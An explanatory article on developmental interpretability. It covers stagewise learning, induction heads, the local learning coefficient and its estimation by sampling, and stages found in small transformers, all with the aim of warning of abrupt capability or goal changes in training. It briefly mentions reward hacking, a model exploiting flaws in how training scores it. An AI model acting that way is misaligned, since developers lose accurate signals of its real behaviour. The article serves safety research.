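# Detecting stages of learning in small neural networks as a way to warn of abrupt changes in large training runs

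## What are developmental stages, and why would anyone want to detect them?

Developmental stages are periods in a neural network's training when its internal computation changes in one particular way, with less change before and after. The name comes from developmental biology, which explains an organism by the steps of its growth from an embryo. Researchers have described stagewise learning in small networks for decades. Since 2023, a group of AI safety researchers has tried to use these stages to detect, or even predict, when a large model gains a capability or begins to pursue a goal its developers did not intend.

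### How a network trains, and what the loss curve leaves out

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A small network in this literature may have around 50,000 parameters or far fewer, while the largest commercial models have billions or more. Training usually starts from random parameter values. At each step, a program feeds the network a batch of examples, computes the loss (a number that measures how wrong the predictions are) and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. For a language model, the examples are passages of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the task is to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so the loss is high when the model confidently predicts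 the wrong token. Every so often the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the parameters at that moment, which researchers need to study the run afterwards.

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers and keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, which every layer can read and add to. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one position to another. At each position, a head gives a weight to every earlier position, then copies in information mainly from those with the largest weights.

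During training, developers watch the loss averaged over a very large number of tokens, which usually falls smoothly. A smooth average can hide abrupt changes. Suppose a new ability matters for one token in ten thousand, and acquiring it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. The average drops by 0.0004, which nobody would spot on a graph, even though the model now predicts those tokens much better.

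Smooth loss curves often seem to hide abrupt changes. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the total loss into the losses of smaller groups of similar examples. They found breakthroughs throughout training that the total loss had obscured, both in a synthetic arithmetic task and in English text. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) examines the losses of individual tokens during training on real language. Each curve it shows falls in a fairly narrow step, but the steps come at widely different times, so their sum looks smooth. The researchers selected these curves for a strong signal, from every part of the run, so they are good evidence that steps occur throughout training but weaker evidence that a model learns every token this way.

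### Induction heads, the best-studied abrupt change

One abrupt change is large enough to show on the averaged loss curve. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found this change in all those with more than one layer (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022).

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For example, a model might read "Mrs" in a story where "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared, with each word treated as one token. To predict "Dursley", a head at the second "Mrs" has to attend to the position of the earlier "Dursley". A head sets its weights by comparing what is stored at the current position with what is stored at each earlier one. But the position of "Dursley" initially holds only the fact that the token there is "Dursley", not that it came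 after "Mrs".

The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies the identity of each token into the next position, so the position of "Dursley" also carries the information "preceded by Mrs". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Mrs" searches for a position with that mark, finds "Dursley" and raises its probability as the next word. This works whatever the two tokens are. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated strings of random tokens, where no memorised phrase could help. A network with a single layer never develops an induction head because it has no earlier layer to do the marking.

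In the models the researchers studied, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The researchers compared each model's loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th. The gap measures in-context learning, which is how much the model's predictions improve when it has more text to go on. The gap was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) before the induction heads formed, and about 0.4 afterwards, where it stayed for the rest of training. The loss curve has a visible bump at the same point. Some predictions got worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley", and after the change the models gave "Potter" a lower probability the first time it followed "Mrs".

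Because these things could have happened together without one causing the others, the Anthropic team also ran experiments. They changed the architecture so that a head could use the preceding token directly, without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models, which otherwise barely learn in context, then acquired the ability, and deeper models acquired it sooner. Removing the induction heads from small finished models also destroyed much of the ability. The team had no such removal experiments for their largest models, and they call that part of the evidence correlational. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that checkpoint. Showing that the capability arrived because the head formed requires evidence from during training.

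Warning of an abrupt change is possible only if something detectable happens before it, and two findings are encouraging. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a two-layer model on human text and divided its training into stages using the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the parameters around a given solution. Previous-token heads strengthened first, and induction heads followed. Even earlier, the heads that would make up this pair had begun to write to and read from the same internal channel, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or in where its heads attended. A structure that forms before the capability it supports is called a precursor. The researchers found this one by looking back over a run whose outcome they knew, with a particular circuit in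 mind.

The other finding comes from *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which identifies the training examples that contributed most to induction heads. The heads' scores jump sharply, but the influential examples are spread evenly over the whole run, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the training samples in the window of the jump. They conclude that the model steadily accumulates what it needs until it crosses a threshold. If so, something measurable may be building up inside the network before the jump. The result also means that developers would find no unusual batch of data to use as a warning.

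### The safety argument

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, July 2023) set out the research programme. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a network, and most of it examines networks after training. Developmental interpretability follows the changes during training. It aims to detect when a network's structure changes, trace each change to a subset of the parameters, and work out how the change fits into the network as a whole. In the ideal case the paper describes, developers could intervene to prevent a dangerous capability or misaligned values from forming, or could abort the run. The programme draws on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same function, developed mainly by Sumio Watanabe.

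Timaeus, the research group that grew out of this programme, began in October 2023. That month its researchers said they concentrate on abrupt changes because they thought that "most of the risk is contained in sudden, undesired changes to values or capabilities" during training. They were also worried about sudden changes of behaviour in a finished model. People who test a model regularly can see where a slowly growing capability is heading, but they get no warning of one that appears between two tests. Olsson and colleagues had voiced a similar concern a year earlier, and gave the example of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the way training scores it.

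A reader asked the Timaeus researchers why dangerous capabilities should arrive abruptly, since a useful part of the network might just gain strength bit by bit. They answered that they did not expect all dangerous capabilities to arrive abruptly, but started with those that do because they considered them more dangerous, as nobody can anticipate them. They added that a part of the network can grow steadily while its effect on the overall computation does not. This is a reasonable way to choose a research topic, but their view that abrupt changes carry "most of the risk" is a judgement they have not backed with measurements. Even a good detector of abrupt changes would miss a harmful capability that developed slowly, unnoticed by developers who never tested for it.

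Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, raised a different doubt in a review posted under *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. She called the programme one of the most interesting in the field, but was not convinced that it should focus mainly on abrupt transitions. She would give more weight to explaining generalisation, or how a model behaves on inputs unlike those it trained on.

The programme has since moved some way in that direction, and its leadership has changed. By early 2025 Timaeus had eight people and around $2.5 million for the year. In a talk that September, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) emphasised how training data shapes a model's internal structure and so its values. In June 2026 Timaeus's leading figures, including Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to found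 Resolution, a nonprofit whose research directors report to Geoffrey Irving, previously the institute's chief scientist. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that it launched as Sequent and changed its name after discovering a start-up already called that.

Singular learning theory is now one of several approaches at Resolution. Its founders hope the theory will identify the "knobs" of training, meaning when to intervene to best influence a model's behaviour, and they look to other research to decide how to set them. Money is no longer the obvious constraint. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in base funding and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. But Resolution rules out large training runs in the same announcement, so any test of a warning system on the most capable models would need the cooperation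 of a company that trains them.

### From a two-layer network to a warning

A frontier training run trains one of the most capable models of its time, and a company usually does it once and at great cost. Several claims must hold before findings about an induction head in a two-layer network can yield a useful warning on such a run, and each claim needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is that stages exist in toy models, which are networks small enough, and trained on tasks simple enough, for researchers to work out what they have learned. Some measurement must then be able to find the stages when researchers don't know in advance what to look for. Scores for induction heads exist only because somebody had already discovered induction heads, and no such score exists for a capability that nobody has thought of. The local learning coefficient is attractive because computing it requires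 no prior theory of what the network is learning.

The measurement must also move early enough to leave time to act, and it must work on large models. This is difficult because of the compute required and because large models learn so many things at once. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* lists "too frequent" transitions among the ways its programme could fail. Transitions might occur almost constantly in some part of the network, and there might be no effective way to decide which ones matter. The paper also lists the opposite possibility, that a few large structures such as induction heads form abruptly and nearly everything else builds up gradually.

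Finally, a warning signal would have to cover goals as well as capabilities. A goal shift changes what a model's behaviour pursues, but it need not make the model better at anything. Hoogland notes that two models can behave identically on the training data and diverge once people use them. In its review of 2024, Timaeus claimed to have verified basic predictions of the theory in small networks, but said this did not establish that the methods would scale to frontier models or make a difference to safety.

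"Detecting" a stage can also mean different things. The easiest is dividing a finished run into stages, because researchers have every checkpoint, know the outcome and can repeat the run if they missed something. For *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), for example, researchers retrained a 14-million-parameter model and saved a copy every 100 steps, because the public checkpoints were too far apart to show induction heads forming. Retraining a model that small takes little compute, but repeating a frontier run isn't feasible. Even defining a stage can require hindsight. Hoogland and colleagues place the boundaries at plateaus, where the smoothed curve of the learning coefficient is nearly flat, and nobody can be sure that a curve has flattened until some time after it has.

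Noticing a change while it happens is harder, because somebody has to compute the measurement at short intervals during training and decide beforehand how large a movement counts as a signal. Olsson and colleagues estimate that induction heads form perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for large models, which is roughly the second day of a hundred-day run. A developer who saved one checkpoint a day would have checkpoints from before and after the change but almost none from during it. Even an alert with no advance notice would have some value, because the developer could pause the run and test the model before training it further or releasing it.

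Forecasting means announcing a change before it begins, with some indication of when it will come. A forecast can miss a change, or it can warn of a capability that never appears in that run. Counting these false alarms requires runs in which nothing happened, which studies of a known change have little reason to include. A forecast of sorts exists for induction heads. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) uses only the batch size and context size to predict when they form. But its formula applies to a structure that researchers already knew how to recognise, and it uses settings chosen before training starts, so it doesn't show whether a measurement taken inside the network could forecast a capability nobody expected.

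## What does the local learning coefficient measure, and how is it estimated?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) of a solution is low when many small changes to its parameters leave the loss unchanged, and high when almost any small change raises the loss. Researchers call a solution with a low LLC degenerate.

The parameters of a neural network can often change without changing its output. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by one weight, w₁, and then by another, w₂. Only the product affects the output, so doubling w₁ and halving w₂ changes nothing. If the correct output is always zero, either weight can have any value while the other is zero, but they can't both be far from zero at once. Much of classical statistics assumes that each parameter setting gives a different function, and that every small change to the parameters changes the function. Statisticians call a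 model singular if it breaks either assumption. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which is named after such models.

### Counting the settings that do almost as well

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC through volume. They start at a local minimum, a parameter setting that no small change can improve, and draw a ball around it. They then choose a tolerance, ε, and collect every setting in the ball whose loss is within ε of the loss at the minimum. As the tolerance shrinks, so does the volume V of this collection, and the LLC describes how fast. For very small ε,

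V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the LLC, c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithmic factor disappears and the volume is simply proportional to ε^λ. The loss in this definition is the average over everything the data source could produce, rather than the loss on one training set. Watanabe had already defined the coefficient for a model's whole parameter space, and Lau and colleagues made the local version explicit.

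Three losses with two parameters show what the exponent means. All have their minimum at the origin, where the loss is zero.

| Loss | Area with loss below ε | LLC | Effect on the area of a tolerance 16 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 16 times smaller |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | about 3.7 ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 4 times smaller |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | about 8 ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 2 times smaller |

For w₁² + w₂² the collection is a disc of radius √ε, so its area is πε. For w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ it is a rounded square whose width and height are both proportional to ε^(1/4), so its area is proportional to ε^(1/2). The third loss is zero along both axes, so the collection is a cross that extends to the edge of whatever region we consider. In the square where both weights run from −1 to 1, |w₁| can be as large as √ε/w₂² or 1, whichever is smaller. Integrating over w₂ gives an area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2), and for small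 ε the first term dominates.

When its correct output is zero, the two-weight network from earlier has a loss proportional to w₁²w₂². For a loss of exactly w₁²w₂², the same calculation gives 4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε). The LLC is 1/2, as for w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, but the multiplicity is 2, so the formula includes a logarithm.

Lau and colleagues show that the LLC, λ, is also roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when an already small loss tolerance is halved. In ordinary models, where the loss looks like a sum of squares, λ is half the number of parameters. In the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, one of the mathematicians who brought the theory to AI safety, gave Filan an example with ten parameters. If the loss near a solution is a sum of ten squares, the LLC is 5. If it is a sum of only eight, two parameters don't affect the loss there, and the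 LLC is 4. A parameter that affects the loss only through its fourth power adds a quarter to the LLC instead of a half.

Picturing a low LLC as a wide valley is misleading, because the loss aw₁² + bw₂² + cw₃² has an LLC of 3/2 for any positive a, b and c, however steep or gentle its sides. Smoothly stretching the parameters also leaves the LLC unchanged, because it changes the constant factor in the volume formula but not the exponent.

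The LLC can depend on the size of the ball. At the point (0, 1), the loss w₁²w₂⁴ looks like w₁², so a small ball around that point gives an LLC of 1/2. A ball large enough to contain the origin gives 1/4. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains that enlarging the ball can never raise the coefficient, because the most degenerate point in a region determines the region's coefficient.

A network can have a low LLC and still compute something complicated in the everyday sense. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter w, between 0 and 1, whose output is w⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. Near w = 1, where the model computes the simple function, the loss grows with the square of the distance and the LLC is 1/2. Near w = 0, where it reproduces the lookup table, the loss grows like w¹⁶ and the LLC is only 1/16. So the LLC measures how precisely this particular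 model's parameters must be set to compute a function. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the example is contrived. They suspect that a low LLC and a simple function are more closely linked in real networks, but they have not proved it.

### What the Hessian misses

The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, is a more familiar description of a minimum. It records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The second derivatives of w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ are 12w₁² and 12w₂², and those of w₁²w₂⁴ are 2w₂⁴, 12w₁²w₂² and, for the mixed derivative, 8w₁w₂³. All of these equal zero at the origin, so both losses have the same Hessian there, a matrix of zeros, although their LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4. The Hessian's trace, largest eigenvalue, rank and anything else computed from it can't distinguish the two losses, because they differ in higher derivatives.

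Hoogland and colleagues compared the two approaches on a transformer of about 50,000 parameters, trained on synthetic regression problems. The Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue revealed only one of the four stage boundaries they found with the LLC. This confirms that the measures differ in practice, but the comparison can't show which is better, because the researchers used plateaus in the LLC curve to define the boundaries.

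### Why Bayesian learning switches suddenly

The theory makes predictions about Bayesian learning, which gives every parameter setting a weight. The weights begin as a prior distribution. After n examples, each setting's weight is proportional to its prior weight times exp(−n × loss), and these weights form the posterior distribution. The free energy of a region of parameter space is minus the logarithm of the total weight inside it, before dividing by the weight of the whole space. The region with the lowest free energy therefore holds most of the posterior.

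Watanabe's free energy formula approximates this quantity for a region around a minimum:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the loss at the minimum and λ is its LLC. The second term follows from the volume law. After n examples, a setting whose loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum has at least e times less weight than the minimum, so the settings that still contribute much are roughly those with loss within 1/n of the minimum. Their volume is about (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of that volume is λ log n. The full formula also has a term in log log n and a constant that depends partly on the region's prior weight.

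Suppose a model has two solutions, and the complex one has a loss 0.01 lower than the simple one and an LLC 5 higher. With n examples, the lower loss favors the complex solution by 0.01n, which grows in proportion to n, while the higher LLC counts against it by 5 log n, which grows more and more slowly.

| Examples (n) | Advantage from lower loss | Handicap from higher LLC | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
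| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | about 45 billion to 1 for the simple solution |
| 3,000 | 30.0 | 40.0 | about 23,000 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | even |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 42.6 | about 1,700 to 1 for the complex solution |
| 6,000 | 60.0 | 43.5 | about 15 million to 1 for the complex solution |

The two solutions balance at about 4,170 examples. Near that point, the odds shift by a factor of e (about 2.7) with every 114 extra examples, so nearly all the posterior moves from one solution to the other within about a thousand examples. The solutions themselves, including their losses and LLCs, stay the same. The calculation leaves out constants that can move the switch. For example, a constant of 5 in favour of the simple solution would delay it to about 4,730 examples.

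The formula is exact only in the limit of many examples, so experiments are needed to determine whether such switches happen at realistic sample sizes. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 18 parameters that must compress six numbers into a layer of two units and then reconstruct them. The network gives each of the six inputs a direction in a plane. In one solution, five directions form a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input, while in another, all six form a hexagon.

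The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7. The hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and an LLC of 8.5, because it fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free, and each adds a half. From these values and the lower-order terms, the researchers predicted that the posterior would switch from pentagons to hexagons at around 600 examples. When they sampled the posterior, using ten datasets at each size, the switch came between 600 and 700. The prediction matched well, but the researchers chose this case partly because its LLCs can be worked out by hand. They warn against reading much into the results below 400 examples, where their method of classifying the samples became unreliable.

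### Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning

Developers train networks by gradient descent, which moves a single parameter setting in small steps, so it can get from one solution to another only by passing through the settings in between. The posterior's weight can instead vanish from one region and build up in a distant one. Another difference is that n in the formula counts examples, while a training run is measured in steps. Murfet told Filan that the relation between the two is unclear.

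The link between the theory and training is therefore an analogy that some experiments support. Chen and colleagues also trained their 18-parameter network by gradient descent, and the loss paused at levels matching the same family of polygon solutions. Each drop in the loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC. But they never saw gradient descent switch from pentagon to hexagon, as the posterior clearly did, and they write that there is "no *necessary* relation" between the two kinds of transition. Their runs started either close to a high-loss solution, so that they would pass through several plateaus, or from samples of the posterior at a small n. Training from an ordinary random start might go differently.

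They proposed a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, whenever gradient descent moves from one solution to another, the posterior would also switch between them at some sample size n. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two. Even if the hypothesis holds in general, a developer couldn't use it to predict when a transition will come in a training run.

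Larger transformers complicate the analogy further. Hoogland and colleagues found that the LLC fell in some stages, whereas the standard switch, like the one in the table, goes from a lower LLC to a higher one. The formula allows a fall, since a lower LLC at the same loss also lowers the free energy, but the researchers say a full theoretical explanation is still missing. Murfet told Filan that carrying the prediction over from Bayesian statistics to training is not rigorously justified. Researchers can use the prediction to decide what to look for, but they then have to check whether it is there.

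### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Mathematicians can calculate the LLC exactly only in special cases. Miki Aoyagi has done this for deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices together, but *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that broadly applicable formulas are still largely unknown even for three-layer networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finds the exact value, but only for polynomials in two variables. A transformer has far too many parameters for these methods.

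Lau and colleagues therefore estimate the LLC by sampling parameter settings near the checkpoint and measuring how much worse they are:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at the checkpoint)

Here n is the number of examples and β is the inverse temperature. Their product controls how strongly the sampling favours low-loss parameter settings. A higher temperature means a smaller β, so the samples spread to settings with higher loss.

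The estimator follows from the volume law. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, then the amount of parameter space at a height of exactly ε above the minimum is proportional to the derivative of V, and so to ε^(λ−1). The sampler weights each parameter setting at that height by exp(−nβε). The average height under these weights is λ/(nβ), so multiplying it by nβ gives λ.

In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), Watanabe proved that β should be close to 1/log n to get the free energy from a single average of this kind. With this β, n times the average loss is approximately nL + λ log n, as in the free energy formula, even for singular models. Lau and colleagues adapted his result to the neighbourhood of one checkpoint.

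They collect the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy version of gradient descent. The procedure is:

1. Load the checkpoint's parameters, w*, and measure the loss there.
2. Draw a small batch of data, then compute the loss and its gradient at the current parameters w. Record the loss.
3. Move the parameters by −(η/2) × [nβ × gradient + γ × (w − w*)], and add random noise with variance η to each one. The gradient pulls towards lower loss, the γ term pulls back towards the checkpoint like a spring, and the noise keeps the parameters from settling.
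4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The resulting sequence of settings is a chain.
5. Discard the early part of the chain, if it has not yet levelled off, and average the remaining recorded losses. Do the same for several independent chains, average the results, subtract the checkpoint's loss and multiply by nβ.

The researcher has to choose the number and length of the chains, the step size η, the inverse temperature β and the localization strength γ (the stiffness of the spring). For their two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, with batches of 100 passages. For the regression transformer, they ran 10 chains of 5,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000. They also reused the same random noise and batches at every checkpoint, which smoothed the curve without changing its overall shape.

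They also changed Watanabe's temperature, setting nβ to m/log m instead of n/log n, where m is the batch size and n is the number of examples. With a million examples, n/log n is about 72,400, so an LLC of 10.9 would mean an average rise in loss of only 0.00015, which is very hard to measure on small batches. For m = 100, m/log m is 100/ln 100, or about 21.7. If the sampled settings have a loss 0.5 higher on average than the checkpoint, the estimated LLC is 21.7 × 0.5, or about 10.9.

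This makes sampling practical, but a rise of 0.5 is a big change for a language model. The LLC is defined for tolerances that shrink to zero, so the estimate can differ from the true value. For example, the loss w⁴ + 0.01w² has an LLC of exactly 1/2, because the square is the larger term very close to zero. But at a height of 0.1 nearly all of the loss comes from the fourth power, so a sampler working at that height would give an estimate close to 1/4. Estimates at a high temperature describe the valley's shape at the scale the sampler covers, which may differ from its shape at the very bottom.

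### How the sampling fails

Hoogland and colleagues describe three ways a chain can go wrong. They detect these failures by plotting the running estimate against the number of steps. In a healthy chain, the estimate rises and then levels off.

Divergence happens when the gradient term is too large. Each step overshoots, the next gradient is larger still, and the estimate explodes. Non-convergence happens when the step size is so small that the chain ends before it has moved far from the checkpoint. The loss is still rising at that point, so the estimate is too low. Escape happens when the spring is too weak and the chain moves to a better solution nearby. The samples may then have a lower loss than the checkpoint, which can make the estimate negative, even though a true LLC is always positive. Chen and colleagues got negative estimates for their most degenerate solutions, although the ranking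 of the solutions was still correct.

Each remedy has a drawback. Reducing the step size prevents divergence, but the chain then needs more steps to converge. Stiffening the spring prevents escape, but it also hides the shape of the loss. For example, if the loss grows as ½w² along one direction, that direction should contribute 0.5 to the LLC. With nβ at 21.7 and γ at 100, the value that Hoogland and colleagues give for their two-layer language model, it contributes only about 0.09, because the spring holds the samples so close that the loss barely rises. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10. They also replaced the ball in the definition with this spring. They conjecture that the two give the same coefficient under suitable conditions on γ, but leave this for future work.

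Researchers choose the sampler's settings largely by trial and error. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists step sizes from 0.003 down to 0.00001 for five experiments on small networks. Lau and colleagues suggest tuning the step size with a standard measure of numerical error and checking that the loss along the chain has flattened, since even a slow upward drift can mean the coefficient is seriously underestimated. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared five samplers on deep linear networks, where the true values are known. The best was a variant of SGLD that adapts its step size to each parameter. But according to the paper, no theory yet explains why these samplers recover local information as well as they do.

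Someone studying a finished run can adjust the settings until every chain behaves well. Hoogland and colleagues tuned theirs on final checkpoints and then tested them on some earlier ones, because settings that work at the end of training can make chains diverge at the beginning. A developer monitoring a run in progress would have to choose the settings before seeing the later checkpoints, and could mistake a badly behaved chain for a change in the network.

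### Checkpoints that are not minima

The theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum, but a network in the middle of training is almost never at one, because its loss is still falling. Researchers estimate the LLC at these checkpoints anyway, and it is not obvious why this works. A chain that starts on a slope should move downhill, which would lower the average loss and therefore the estimate, perhaps below zero.

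A simple case shows the size of this effect. If the loss around the checkpoint were a plain slope with a gradient of length 1, the chain would drift downhill until the spring balanced the pull. With nβ at 21.7 and γ at 100, this drift would lower the estimate by about 4.7, or by about 1.2 if the gradient were half as long. An estimate in mid-training therefore depends on both the shape of the valley and the steepness of the slope, and a change in either can move the curve.

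In practice, the estimates have been better behaved than this might suggest. Chen and colleagues got sensible results throughout training, and Hoogland and colleagues got stable ones when the spring holding the sampler near the current parameters was strong enough. Hoogland and colleagues call it "*a priori* quite surprising" that the procedure works far from a minimum. They speculate that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of a different function that does have a critical point at the current parameters, but they leave the question open.

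Hoogland and colleagues also depart from the theory's requirement that the loss come from independent observations. A language model predicts every token in a passage, and the contexts for those predictions overlap. For the regression transformer, they compared their usual estimates with ones based on a loss that meets the requirement. The two methods put the checkpoints in the same order and gave nearly the same values, except at the final checkpoint, where the usual method gave a higher estimate.

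Because of these departures from the theory, researchers mostly compare estimates made with the same settings and pay less attention to individual values. Lau and colleagues found that the estimator matched the known values in deep linear networks, but nobody knows the true value for a language model. Murfet told Filan that the absolute values for such models are most likely wrong, and that he has more confidence in the changes between checkpoints.

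## Which stages have been found in small transformers?

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed answer. The researchers estimated the LLC throughout the training of two networks: a language model with about 3.4 million parameters, trained on human text, and a regression transformer with about 52,000 parameters, trained on synthetic data. Each LLC curve divides the training run into five stages, and in four of the five the researchers could describe how the network had changed. An earlier version of the paper had "Drives" in its title instead of "and". The current wording fits the evidence better, because the researchers observed that changes in the LLC and changes in the network roughly coincide, and they write that establishing a cause is beyond the scope of the paper.

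### Finding the boundaries

Estimates of the LLC are noisy, so Hoogland and colleagues first fitted a smooth curve to them. They then placed a boundary wherever the curve's slope was zero or nearly zero. The slope passes through zero at a peak or a trough, but it may never quite reach zero when the LLC rises, pauses and rises again. In those cases, they placed the boundary at the flattest point of the pause if the slope there was below a set tolerance.

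The reasoning is by analogy with how the Bayesian posterior switches between solutions. A plateau in the LLC curve would correspond to the network staying near one solution, and a rise or fall to the network moving from one solution to another. The researchers expect these moves to be gradual in larger networks, with brief pauses between them. A stage in this sense need not be abrupt, and the last one in the language model takes up two thirds of the training run.

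The researchers measured the slope of the LLC against the logarithm of the step number, because the LLC changes less and less as training progresses. In the language model, the LLC rose by 22.5 over the 5,600 steps of the second stage and by 8.6 over the 8,500 steps of the fourth, so the earlier rise was four times as fast per step. But the step number grew about sevenfold during the second stage and only doubled during the fourth, so the two rises are about equally steep against the logarithm. This choice affects where the boundaries fall, because a late plateau has to be much flatter per step than an early one to count as a boundary.

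The result also depends on the spacing between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance. Once these are fixed, a program can find the boundaries without further human judgement, but other choices could give other stages. The last stage of the language model, for example, may contain further stages, but the estimates there were too noisy for the researchers to draw a conclusion.

### Five stages on human text

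The language model has two layers of eight attention heads each and lacks the feed-forward blocks that most transformers use to process each position separately. The researchers trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They cut the tokenizer's vocabulary to 5,000 tokens, a tenth of its usual size, so many ordinary words are split into pieces, such as "strugg" and "le".

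| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which (bigrams) |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens (n-grams), and the use of position |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

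A network that relies on bigrams looks only at the current token and predicts whatever usually follows it. To test for this, Hoogland and colleagues counted how often each token followed each other token in the training data, then compared the network's predictions with those frequencies. The match was closest around step 900, at the end of LM1, when the score was only 0.3 nats above the best possible value. They think the small vocabulary may have made the plateau at this point more prominent. With a larger vocabulary, each particular pair is rarer.

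After step 900, the network began to use longer sequences. For example, it receives the word "Supreme" as the tokens "S", "up" and "reme", and to predict the last one reliably it must use both earlier tokens and their order. It gets information about order from the positional embedding, the parameters that mark each token's place in the passage. When the researchers set these parameters to zero, the loss hardly changed at checkpoints before step 900 but rose at later ones. They also listed 1,000 common three-token sequences and 1,000 common four-token sequences. During LM2, the network's predictions of the final token in these sequences improved much more than its predictions at the same positions in ordinary text.

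The induction circuit formed during LM3 and LM4. Two heads in the first layer became previous-token heads, and two in the second layer became induction heads. The stages are less cleanly divided than the table suggests, because some first-layer heads already attended more to the previous token in LM2, and the scores of the two previous-token heads rose through both LM3 and LM4. LM4 ended after about 1.7 billion tokens, whereas induction heads formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied. So the timing of even the best-understood abrupt change varies with the network and its training setup.

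The small fall in the LLC during LM3 has no confirmed explanation, though the researchers suggest it may be related to how the heads interact. They also trained a one-layer language model, which cannot form induction heads. Like the two-layer model, it reached its best bigram score, began to use position and started to improve on common sequences at step 900. However, its LLC fell between steps 400 and 900, so step 900 was its second boundary rather than its first. In both models, a fall in the LLC came before a visible bump in the loss. Such a fall might be useful as an early signal, but the researchers noticed the pattern afterwards and did not closely investigate the fall in the one-layer model.

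The method can miss a lot of learning, as LM5 shows. The loss fell by 0.34 in this stage, nearly as much as it did while the induction heads were forming, yet the LLC rose by only 1.77 and the researchers found no significant change in the network. The model must have learned something to improve its predictions by that much, perhaps many things that were each too small to produce a plateau or a steep rise in the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to stand out in the curve.

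### A change the loss hardly shows

The regression transformer solves small prediction problems. Each problem has four hidden weights, drawn at random, and up to eight examples. Each example consists of four input numbers and an answer, which is the weighted sum of the inputs plus a little noise. If the weights are 2, −1, 0 and 1 and the inputs are 1, 0.5, −1 and 2, the answer is 3.5 before the noise. The network has to predict each answer from the examples that came before it. Because every problem has new weights, it can't succeed by remembering old ones.

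| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | To predict about zero, whatever the examples |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | To work out the weights from the examples (in-context learning) |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | To specialise in inputs of typical size |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | To specialise further |
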